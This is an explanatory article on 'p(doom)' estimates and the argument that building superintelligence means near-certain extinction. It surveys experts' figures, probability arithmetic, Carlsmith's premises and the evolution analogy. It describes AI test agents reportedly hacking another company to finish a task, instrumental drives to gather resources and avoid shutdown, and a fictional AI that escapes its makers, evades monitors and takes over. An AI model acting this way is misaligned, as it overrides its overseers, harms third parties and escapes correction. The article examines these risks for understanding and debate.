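# Claims that superintelligence means near-certain doom, and the unpredictable routes to catastrophe

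## Superintelligence, doom and what a probability of doom states

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial system that would far outperform the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including science, planning and persuasion. Several AI companies have said that they mean to build one. Some researchers think that doing so will kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, put that view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many others in the field take the danger seriously but put the odds nearer one in ten, and some think the danger is negligible. People on all sides tend to state their views as percentages, which are hard to compare because one person may be estimating the chance that every human dies within ten years and another the chance that machines take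 charge at any time in the future.

### The basic terms

A chess engine is not a superintelligence, because it can beat every grandmaster but do nothing else. Nor is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system at human level across all cognitive domains. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect AGI to come first. They think the gap might be short, because systems that can do AI research could produce much stronger successors within months or a few years, a process known as recursive self-improvement. An AI may also be dangerous without meeting the definition of superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that an AI becomes "very useful or very dangerous" once it surpasses enough human capabilities, even if not all of them,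 according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what its makers, or humanity, want. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, Hugging Face, to solve a problem, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This is an example of misalignment, because OpenAI wanted the agents to solve a problem but not to hack another company to do it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish this kind of misalignment from misuse, where the system does what its user asks and the user has harmful intentions.

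The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A system could pass every ethics exam and still put all its effort into computing digits of pi, because knowing what people value does not make a system act on it. The thesis concerns only what is possible and leaves open how often a given way of training AI would produce such a system. Much of the later argument is about that question.

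Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different goals have reasons to use the same means. Suppose one system is developing a malaria vaccine and another is calculating digits of pi. Both would make more progress with more computers and money, and neither would make any after someone switched it off. Each therefore has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, although nobody gave it either as a goal. Together, the two theses explain why people can fear a machine without thinking it hates anyone.

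### What people count as doom

People use "doom" to mean any of four outcomes, which are not equally bad or equally likely. Every human might die. Most humans might die, and the survivors might or might not recover. Humanity might survive, perhaps even in comfort, but permanently lose control to machines, which is called permanent disempowerment. Or civilisation might collapse, leaving a remnant to rebuild without states, industry or trade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some speakers mean only literal extinction, while others include collapse or the loss of control.

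Researchers often use the phrase "existential risk" instead, but it also covers more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it to include both the annihilation of intelligent life on Earth and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Grey and Segerie call a disaster catastrophic if it strikes around a tenth of the world's population, and existential only if humanity can never recover its full potential. By that test, a permanent disempowerment in which nobody dies is existential, but a collapse followed by rebuilding is not.

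Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complained that people who use one word for all this talk past each other, and a reader, Vladimir Nesov, replied with an invented conversation that shows how. Alice says her probability of doom is 90%, by which she means disempowerment. Bob says his is 5%, by which he means extinction. Bob in fact thinks disempowerment 95% likely and accepts it as the price of having AI. The two of them expect nearly the same future, and Alice goes away believing that Bob is an optimist. (Their real disagreement, over whether that future is worth accepting, never comes up.)

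In 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, gave a separate probability for each of several bad outcomes. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* lays them out. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave 11% to most humans dying because of a takeover, and a further 9% to most humans dying for other reasons around the arrival of powerful AI, such as a more destructive war. He gave another 15% to humanity spoiling its future in some other way during this period, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia. Takeover, the other deaths and the other failures add up to 46%, his probability that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI. The press reported this as a 50% chance of doom, although his probability that most humans would die was 20%.

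Doom, where nothing more specific stands next to it, will mean human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future.

### One view, many figures

The outcome is only one of the things that a bare percentage leaves out. There is also the condition. "If anyone builds superintelligence, the chance of doom is 90%" is a conditional probability, and it is silent on whether anyone will. To get the chance of doom from that source all things considered, one multiplies by the chance that superintelligence comes about:

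P(doom from superintelligence) = P(doom, if someone builds it) × P(someone builds it)

If the first factor is 90% and the second is 50%, their product is 45%. Other routes to disaster, such as terrorists using a weaker AI to make a weapon, would add to that figure.

A probability of doom also depends on its deadline. A hypothetical researcher gives a 90% chance of losing control if superintelligence arrives, a 50% chance that it arrives this century and a 10% chance that it arrives within ten years. She also thinks that half of all takeovers would kill everyone, and that loss of control and any killing would quickly follow superintelligence's arrival. Her opinions stay the same throughout the table.

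| What she is giving odds on | Calculation | Her figure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, if anyone builds superintelligence | stated directly | 90% |
| Loss of control this century, all things considered | 0.9 × 0.5 | 45% |
| Every human dead this century | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 22.5% |
| Loss of control within ten years | 0.9 × 0.1 | 9% |
| Every human dead within ten years | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 4.5% |

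A journalist who asked for her "p(doom)" could print any of these numbers, and readers would think the highest and lowest came from opposing camps.

Two people can also give the same number while disagreeing deeply. A colleague who thinks superintelligence is 90% likely within ten years, and loss of control only 10% likely if it comes, also arrives at 9%. News of a breakthrough in AI capabilities would raise the researcher's figure sharply but barely change the colleague's. News of a breakthrough in alignment could lower either figure, but it would support the colleague's existing view that loss of control is unlikely. King makes a related point when he lists the questions that different versions of p(doom) depend on: whether present language models can lead to AGI at all, whether AGI would soon become superintelligence, and how hard a superintelligence would be to align.

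A probability of doom also depends, less visibly, on how hard people try to prevent it. In the discussion of his 2023 figures, Christiano said that his 15% probability of a takeover by AI systems that humans build would rise to about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. He added that "no effort" was hard to define.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a conditional claim. As Scher and colleagues quote it, it concerns superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Someone could accept that claim completely and still expect humanity to survive, because they expect governments to forbid the project or the techniques to change. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, are proposing a treaty to stop it. So when somebody calls doom near-certain, it is sensible to ask whether they mean doom if superintelligence is built this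 way or doom overall. Here, "near-certain doom claim" means that the probability of doom is roughly 95% or more if someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods.

### From a forum comment to the headlines

Tim Tyler, a programmer, seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and AI. He wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suspected that attention-seeking was part of the reason. His examples were the Doomsday Clock and a book by the astronomer Martin Rees, and by doom he meant the end of the world in general. The Canadian newspaper L'Express also traces the term to 2009, citing the *New York Times*, and credits Yudkowsky with making it popular.

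The term p(doom) was slang within a small community for over a decade. It came into wider use in 2023, after the release of the language model GPT-4, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in machine learning, began to warn publicly of the danger and hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. By January 2024 King wanted people to stop using the term. He thought that people had begun to use a high p(doom) to show they belonged to the group, and that outsiders heard an invented number attached to a strange claim and dismissed both.

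In September 2026 the term reached a very large audience. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) observed that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and that the difference this time was the reach. Coxon's post had over 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

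Reports soon confused two separate statements. Coxon wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability in that sentence; Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post. The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and replied in Coxon's support. CBS News quotes him as saying, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." L'Express nonetheless attributes the estimate of 10% within ten years to Coxon. The L.A. Times article correctly reports that Hubinger was speaking of the next decade, but the summary above it has Anthropic researchers estimating a chance above 10% "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to a little over four.

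A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, also included outcomes other than extinction. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" in the next few years, again with no percentage.

Hubinger's figure is personal, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out, and Anthropic has not adopted it. It is also an unconditional probability. He said in a follow-up that current models pose a low risk and that his worry is superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. If nearly all of his 10% comes from superintelligence, his probability of doom given superintelligence must be higher, unless he is sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2036. If he gave its arrival even odds, that conditional probability would be above 20%. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week,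 made only a conditional prediction. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if it is built "without more robust alignment", and wrote that "most people could die" if that happens.

### Whose number means what

The best-known estimates from individuals differ as much in outcome, deadline and condition as in size. Hinton's figure of 10% within a decade comes from a BBC interview in September 2026 and appears in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

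| Person | Figure and date | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99%, reported September 2026 | "p(doom)", with no deadline or condition reported | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | No percentage in the book's claim, 2025 | Human extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques | Scher and colleagues |
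| Geoffrey Hinton | About 10%, September 2026 | AI killing all humans within a decade | International Business Times |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10%, September 2026 | AI killing all humans within a decade | CBS News |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20%, 2023 | "that it turns out catastrophic" | Scher and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25%, 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Around 20%, reported September 2026 | "p(doom)", with no deadline reported | Axios |
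| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number, reported September 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |

Lists of estimates of the probability of doom usually put Yudkowsky's at above 95%, undated, and LeCun's at below 0.01%, dated April 2024. Readers can easily misread Yudkowsky's figure beside the others if they forget the condition that he and Soares attach to their argument.

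The numbers alone don't show whether Amodei, at 25%, is more pessimistic than Hubinger, at "above 10%". Amodei's figure is for things going really badly, which could happen without everyone dying, and he set no deadline. Scher and colleagues quote another version, in which he gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which also need not mean that everyone dies. Bengio's 20% is broad in a different way, because it includes misuse by humans, which the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares does not depend on. In explaining his number, Bengio gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human level within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that either AI systems or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale.

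Hinton has given several figures for the probability of doom, partly because he sometimes gives only his own judgement and sometimes takes other people's into account. In June 2024 he said that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of others. Both are honest answers to "what is your p(doom)?", and a reader who sees only one of them cannot tell whether it includes that adjustment.

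He also says openly that the numbers are guesses. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling", and he told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, in the same interview in which he called 10% not unreasonable. LeCun, at the other end of the range, also says that any guess is a wild one. Christiano called his 2023 figures best guesses and advised readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, since he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

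## The argument for near-certain extinction and its arithmetic

Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer their claim as a gut feeling. Yudkowsky set out his reasons in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of several dozen numbered points that he called rants, having failed several times to organise them better. The 2025 book makes much the same case for a general audience. Neither work lays out its argument as premises and a conclusion, but five premises carry most of it:

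1. Developers grow an AI system by training it, and do not design what goes on inside.
2. Training does not settle what the system ends up wanting.
3. Almost nothing it might end up wanting leaves room for humans.
4. If it came into conflict with humanity, it would win.
5. Humanity's first fatal error with such a system would be its last, so nobody could learn from it.

Someone who accepts all five claims should expect a superintelligence made with anything like present methods to kill everyone, but rejecting even one may be enough to avoid that conclusion.

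### The case for each premise

To make a language model, a developer starts with billions of random numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure feeds the model text and adjusts every weight slightly, in whichever direction makes the right output more likely. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that after billions of repetitions the model reliably gives intelligent answers. Nobody can look at the finished numbers and work out how the model will behave. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book for Lawfare, repeats its comparison with parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour. This premise is close to true by definition, since Yudkowsky and Soares are only discussing systems made roughly as they are now. It matters because engineers who could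 read a system's goals in its weights might be able to correct those goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to describe behavior, without implying emotion. The chess program Stockfish wants to win in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits its opponent's mistakes. They expect training for success to produce wants of this kind that differ from what the trainers intended. Evolution is their main example. Early humans who enjoyed sweet things ate more energy-rich food and survived. Their descendants inherited a taste for sweetness rather than a desire for energy, and so invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to win human approval might, once it had the power, drug people so that they expressed happiness.

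*AGI Ruin* adds a reason to expect such a mismatch. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail. But a system with the wrong goal that behaves well in every exercise scores as highly as one with the right goal, so training does not correct the goal. Yudkowsky concludes that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good conduct will.

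The premise about room for humans is that a superintelligence would treat us much as people treat orangutans. People clear the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, and most of them would be happy for the orangutans to thrive somewhere else. The premise requires a stronger claim than the mild form of instrumental convergence. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a post written after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for the case as explicit premises, states that claim: most goals would give a system reason to kill all humans if it found an easy and reliable way. Its author thinks this is true because humans could threaten the system and use resources that it could put to other ends. The next section tests this premise and the one about training against the evidence.

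Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity in a conflict with superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire, and an AI could copy itself in minutes, while a human takes about twenty years to grow up. It might also use science nobody has discovered yet. They think even an AI no cleverer than a moderate human genius would beat us, because it could work around the clock in many coordinated copies. The sections on control, on predicting the result, and on biology and nanotechnology discuss different parts of the premise that AI would win.

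The last premise is that the makers of a system strong enough to overpower humanity can't learn from their mistakes. They can switch off a weaker system that turns out to have bad goals and try something else, but if the stronger system has bad goals, nobody is left to try again. Yudkowsky calls the first run of such a system the first critical try. The book compares this to the similar problem engineers face with space probes, which they can't easily repair after launch. The section on the single chance covers whether AI development has to include one such moment.

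### What Yudkowsky does not claim

*AGI Ruin* sets a low bar for success. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could do some great and useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for a perfectly moral machine or a proof of safety, and he says that if anyone survives at all, the AI's builders have solved alignment. He thinks that builders who got that far could bring the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort, and that nearly all the difficulty lies in making extinction less than certain.

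He also does not think the problem is impossible in principle. If we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he writes, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He thinks humanity could also find the answers itself, given a century and unlimited retries. He expects it to have neither, because once one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, about five others will be able to do so within two years. A careful company that built only weak, safe systems would not change the outcome, since a less careful company would soon build a strong system.

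In 2022 he thought the first builders would have to use their AI for a "pivotal act", a single intervention large enough to stop everyone else. His example of the power needed was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he said he didn't advocate it. In the book, he and Soares instead want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Kraus describes their proposed treaty, which would monitor most high-performance AI chips and end any research that could lead to superintelligence.

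The reply to Chalmers includes a separate premise that humanity will very probably not achieve a breakthrough in either alignment or global coordination in time. Its author expects humanity to destroy itself within five years of inventing "STEM-level AGI", a lower threshold than superintelligence, defined as AI that can reason about the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. The author also warns that everyone who expects ruin reached that view by combining many lines of evidence, which they weighted differently, rather than by a crisp deduction.

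### Multiplying the premises

Even so, anyone who wants to put a number on the five premises has to obey the rules of probability. The chance that all of them are true is a product in which each factor assumes that the earlier premises hold:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3) × P(5, given 1 to 4)

| Probability of each premise, given the earlier ones | Probability of all five |
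|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 95% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 3% |

A reader who considers each premise 90% likely would still be far from near-certain of the conclusion. To be 95% sure of it, she would need to be 99% sure of each premise. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. That figure would require 99.9% confidence in each premise.

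The premises need not be equally likely. If the one about training methods has a probability of 100%, the other four need about 98.7% each for the product to reach 95%. If four premises are at 99% and the fifth is at 60%, the product is about 58%, and greater confidence in the first four could not raise it above 60%.

The product is a lower bound on a reader's probability of doom if someone builds superintelligence, because AI might also cause doom in ways the argument doesn't cover. For example, if training does determine the system's goals and the system obeys its owner, the second premise is false, but the owner might still use the system to kill everyone. A reader who gives each premise 90% must put the probability of doom at 59% or higher.

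### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating is a trap. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the reference site Arbital, illustrates his objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver wrote that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination, with at best a 50% chance at each, and so had at most a 2% chance overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

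Silver might have been right to think the nomination unlikely in advance. According to Arbital, his mistake was probably in his estimates for the later stages. A candidate who has already passed four difficult tests is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chance of passing the fifth should go up. Forecasters know this in principle, but they find it hard to raise their estimates enough when they are only imagining the earlier successes.

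People also hesitate to assign extreme probabilities. Giving 80% to each of ten steps sounds generous, but it yields only 11% overall, and a motivated sceptic can always add another step. Some steps may also be unnecessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which never happened because Trump already had the delegates he needed. Yudkowsky calls the method "doomed" and recommends against anyone using it.

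That goes too far, because the formula for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem. It gives a wrong answer only when someone puts in wrong numbers or treats an optional step as essential. Yudkowsky's targets included a blogger who had broken down the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. The blogger replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, agreeing that people can misuse the method.

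Applied to AI, the complaint is that a reader may overlook the word "given" in the formula. She may think that a superintelligence would probably lose a fight with humanity because its makers would be watching it closely. But she has to judge that premise assuming the earlier ones are true, which means the makers have trained a superintelligence that wants something fatal to humans and nobody has fixed it. She may trust the makers' vigilance less under those assumptions.

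### Many ways to fail

Soares has a different objection to treating doom as conjunctive, a chain of events that must all happen. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he described it as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several events would be enough. He complained that people kept asking how he could be so confident of humanity hitting the narrow target of catastrophe, when he thinks survival is the narrow target. He put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI at over 90% "in our lifetimes", not counting deliberate misuse.

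He lists many things that have to go right. A leading developer needs a plan for using its AI to stop anyone else's from destroying the world, and enough of a lead to carry it out. Governments must not get in the way. Alignment researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, mostly without a real AGI to study. Their managers have to tell true solutions from false ones under great pressure, and nobody can leak the technology. If five such things each had an independent 50% chance, all five would go right about 3% of the time.

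This calculation has the same weakness as Silver's, but its bias favours doom. The title of the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* refers to that possibility. The hurdles are not independent, because a society that handles one well will probably handle the others well too.

Suppose humanity must clear five hurdles to survive. There is an 80% chance that it is generally bad at clearing them, with a 20% chance of success at each, and a 20% chance that it is generally good at it, with a 90% chance of success at each. The chance of survival is then 12%, nearly all of it from the case in which humanity is competent. Averaging the two cases first gives a 34% chance for each hurdle, and multiplying five of those together would wrongly put survival at 0.5%.

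Soares concedes that listing more problems can't push his probability of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He also allows that a good enough technical solution might make some of the other hurdles unnecessary. But he thinks humanity's record is poor, and cites the American government's early response to COVID, when it banned private testing. The one thing he says would defeat his argument is humanity quickly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about anything else.

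One reader, titotal, pointed out that the list assumes a rogue AI would defeat humanity, which is one of the claims in dispute. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human scientific ability is a low standard to beat. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed some 2,500 years of human thought about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself.

A step in a chain of argument can also be disjunctive, meaning that any one of several things would make it true. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) gives several advantages an AI scientist might have over human ones, such as speed and mathematical ability, any of which could be enough for it to outperform them quickly. If there were five, each with an independent 50% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was would be 97%. That would justify great confidence in one step of the argument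 for doom without making the other steps any likelier. The 97% would be too high if the advantages shared a weakness, for instance if they were all of little use when progress had to wait for slow physical experiments.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's report is the best-known attempt to estimate the danger premise by premise. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave probabilities to six claims about the world by 2070, each assuming the ones before it:

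1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy.
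4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's overall estimate in April 2021 was about 5%, which he called highly unstable. By May 2022 he had raised it to above 10%. He anticipated the risk of the multiple-stage fallacy, or something like it, and added an appendix on the problems that multi-step arguments can cause.

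The two estimates could come from the same chain of premises with different probabilities assigned to them. Six equal factors that multiply to 5% are about 61% each, and for 10% they are about 68%. For Soares to reach 90% from the same premises, his probabilities would have to average above 98%. The structure of the argument is consistent with either Soares's probabilities or Carlsmith's.

Some of the gap exists because the two men are estimating different things. Carlsmith's 5% includes the possibility that nobody builds such systems by 2070, while the near-certain doom claim is conditional on someone building them. His deadline could explain the whole difference between 5% and 95% only if the first two premises had a joint probability of about 5%. On the other hand, his definition of catastrophe includes outcomes short of extinction. Carlsmith also puts less weight than some writers on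 sudden leaps in capability and on one system coming to dominate the world.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) identify four main ways humanity might avoid destruction. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If both fail and such systems appear, alignment may save us because their goals give them no reason to destroy us. If alignment also fails, oversight may save us because people reliably detect the dangerous systems and disable them.

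Cappelen and colleagues picture these as four slices of Swiss cheese, where disaster happens only if it passes through a hole in every slice. The probability of doom is therefore the product of the probabilities of four failures, each conditional on the earlier ones. They count as doom extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy over the next few thousand years, including through misuse, but not a future in which machines govern and still leave people a good deal of freedom.

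They doubt that any of the slices is very solid. AI that helps to improve AI might push progress past a technical plateau, and even if it didn't, millions of human-level systems in charge of factories and weapons could be dangerous enough. A ban would need agreement among rivals who each stand to gain by continuing development. Companies want AI workers that advance the company's interests, which often conflict with other people's. Oversight depends on people and switches that can fail, and even tiny risks add up over thousands of years. In a later reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues also doubted that humanity could deter systems far more powerful than itself.

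They apply their method to five imaginary people. Each row below gives one person's probability that each way of surviving works if the earlier ones have failed. The last column leaves out the two plateaus and multiplies only the probabilities that alignment and oversight fail, so it better matches a claim about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence.

| Person | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom overall | Doom, if both plateaus fail |
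|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% | 81% |

The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by only a factor of nine on each way of surviving. Cappelen and colleagues think that the strong optimist is being unreasonable, and that the risk is at least 5%. To keep it below that, someone who gave the two plateaus an 80% chance of saving us between them would need at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight worked if they didn't. (The authors' arithmetic slips once. They say that survival chances between 5% and 25% on each of the four give a doom of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower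 figure should be 32%.)

Even their pessimist does not claim that doom is near-certain. To get to 95% in the last column, alignment and oversight would each have to fail about 97.5% of the time. If alignment works only when five separate things go right, each with a 50% chance, it works about 3% of the time and fails about 97%. Soares's long list of hurdles is thus a reason to enter a low number in one column of the table. Someone who thought most of those hurdles were optional could use the same formula with a higher number.

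Yudkowsky's warning applies to this method too. Doom here requires every way of surviving to fail, so adding a fifth way can only lower its estimated probability. The failures may also be correlated. A system that is good at hiding its goals would make both alignment and oversight harder, and whoever fills in the last two columns has to account for that.

The ways of surviving can even undermine each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety device had not stopped it. Because the device works, nobody is frightened enough to demand a ban, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the device and destroys humanity. Successful oversight has therefore lowered the chance of a cultural plateau. This interaction makes the conditional probabilities harder to guess, but it is not a reason to let the city be destroyed, and Cappelen and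 colleagues say that their point does not rule out preventing any given accident.

### Three unsettled questions

Kraus thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares make an intriguing case but leave open three questions that decide how large the risk is.

Kraus asks how hard it is to align a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies heavily on an analogy with evolution, but evolution had no supervisor who could pause it, set clever tests and make changes. People might also use weaker AI systems to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to find the answers by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system clever enough to help and aligned enough not to murder anyone.

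Kraus also asks whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over. The book tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its makers, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. Kraus points out that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable gets past. For example, the company could have guarded the weights better, and cheaper AI systems could have read Sable's messages for signs of a plot. He adds that billions of other capable AI agents might exist by then, with their own reasons to stop any one system from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to collude with each other and leave humans out. Kraus answers that alignment might not need to be perfect to prevent that.

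Kraus also questions the story's account of what happens before anyone builds a superintelligence. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, and Kraus finds it implausible that in a world with such capable AI, its makers would do no real safety testing and no government would have meaningful rules for AI. Job losses, scams or an attack with a biological weapon might have alarmed the public long before, and each generation of AI could have helped to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares think such methods would fail at the step from systems too weak to kill everyone to the first one that could. Kraus replies that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp break at that step.

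## Whether a trained superintelligence would have goals fatal to humans

Two of the five premises are about goals. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training does not determine which goals a system ends up with, and that almost any goals it might have would be fatal to humans. Someone can accept the first premise and reject the second. For example, a company might fail to give its AI the goal it intended but, by luck, end up with a system that has no reason to harm anyone.

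### What natural selection produced

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. Biologists use the term inclusive genetic fitness for, roughly, how many copies of a person's genes reach later generations through their own children or through relatives. Selection for this fitness shaped human brains for hundreds of thousands of years, yet hardly anyone cares about it. People want sex, good food, friends, status and often children, all of which used to result in more copies of their genes. Once people learned to have sex without having babies, many did.

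Yudkowsky concludes that even intensive training on a simple, exact criterion need not produce a mind that pursues that criterion. He gives human evolution so much weight because it is the only known case of an optimising process producing general intelligence.

He also stresses how late the mismatch appeared. In his rough chronology, modern humans arose over 50,000 years, and farming arrived about 40,000 years in without breaking the link between what people wanted and how many descendants they had. Contraception broke it near the end, in a burst of new technology. Anyone who had studied humans before then would have concluded that their desires reliably led to more humans. An AI's goals might likewise match its makers' intentions while it is weak and diverge from them soon after it becomes powerful.

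One objection is that evolution didn't fail. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and finds that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. That is true, but it is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument. As a participant in the discussion of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* observes, nobody claims that humans have suddenly acquired new drives. We have roughly the drives that selection gave us, but they lead to different results in our present surroundings. The gene count shows that drives which don't aim at spreading genes can still spread them for a very long time. How reassuring this is about a superintelligence depends on whether anyone could repair the damage when its drives stop serving the goal it was trained for.

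### How far the comparison with AI holds

Most critics grant that people don't pursue genetic fitness, but deny that this reveals much about AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues that evolution worked on two levels and AI training does not. Genes gave a newborn brain its reflexes and drives, and the brain then learned for a lifetime. It took billions of small learning steps for each step of evolution, but nearly everything it learned was lost when the person died. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the network that does the learning and keep the result.

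The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new kinds of problems but its good conduct will not. Humans went through something similar. Pope attributes this to culture, which let people pass on learning that had previously died with them. Learning within a lifetime is so much faster than genetic change that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI training already accumulates what the network learns, so on Pope's account AI will not make a comparable leap.

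*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* objects that this standard is too strict. If understanding the mechanism behind a past event stopped us from using it as a precedent, we would have to discard most arguments from precedent. One reply in the discussion of the *Response* is that human evolution and AI development have different causal structures. Human evolution would have gone exactly as it did even if AI development were going to be entirely free of alignment problems, so it can't tell us whether AI development will be free of them.

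That answer holds for the leap in abilities if AI development lacks the second level, but it may acquire one. An AI that keeps notes, learns on the job and passes its discoveries to copies of itself could learn a great deal between rounds of training, faster than its developers can correct it.

Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, also argue that training shapes a network far more directly than evolution shaped brains. Evolution could change a mind only by changing the genes that start it growing, and it could not correct what anyone learned during their life. Training adjusts every weight in a network, and developers choose both the data and the rewards. If they see a bad habit forming, they can stop training, relabel the examples and resume. Critics usually reply that developers can change every weight without knowing what the weights mean, so a developer who wants to remove a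 desire for power still has to find out which ones to change.

The philosopher Will MacAskill made similar points in his review of the book. Evolution did not select for creatures that would keep pursuing fitness in unfamiliar environments, but developers will deliberately try to build AI systems that behave well in them. Developers can observe an AI in a huge range of situations, including ones designed to tempt it, and use interpretability tools to see part of what happens inside it. They can also train against a general desire for power, which evolution strongly favored.

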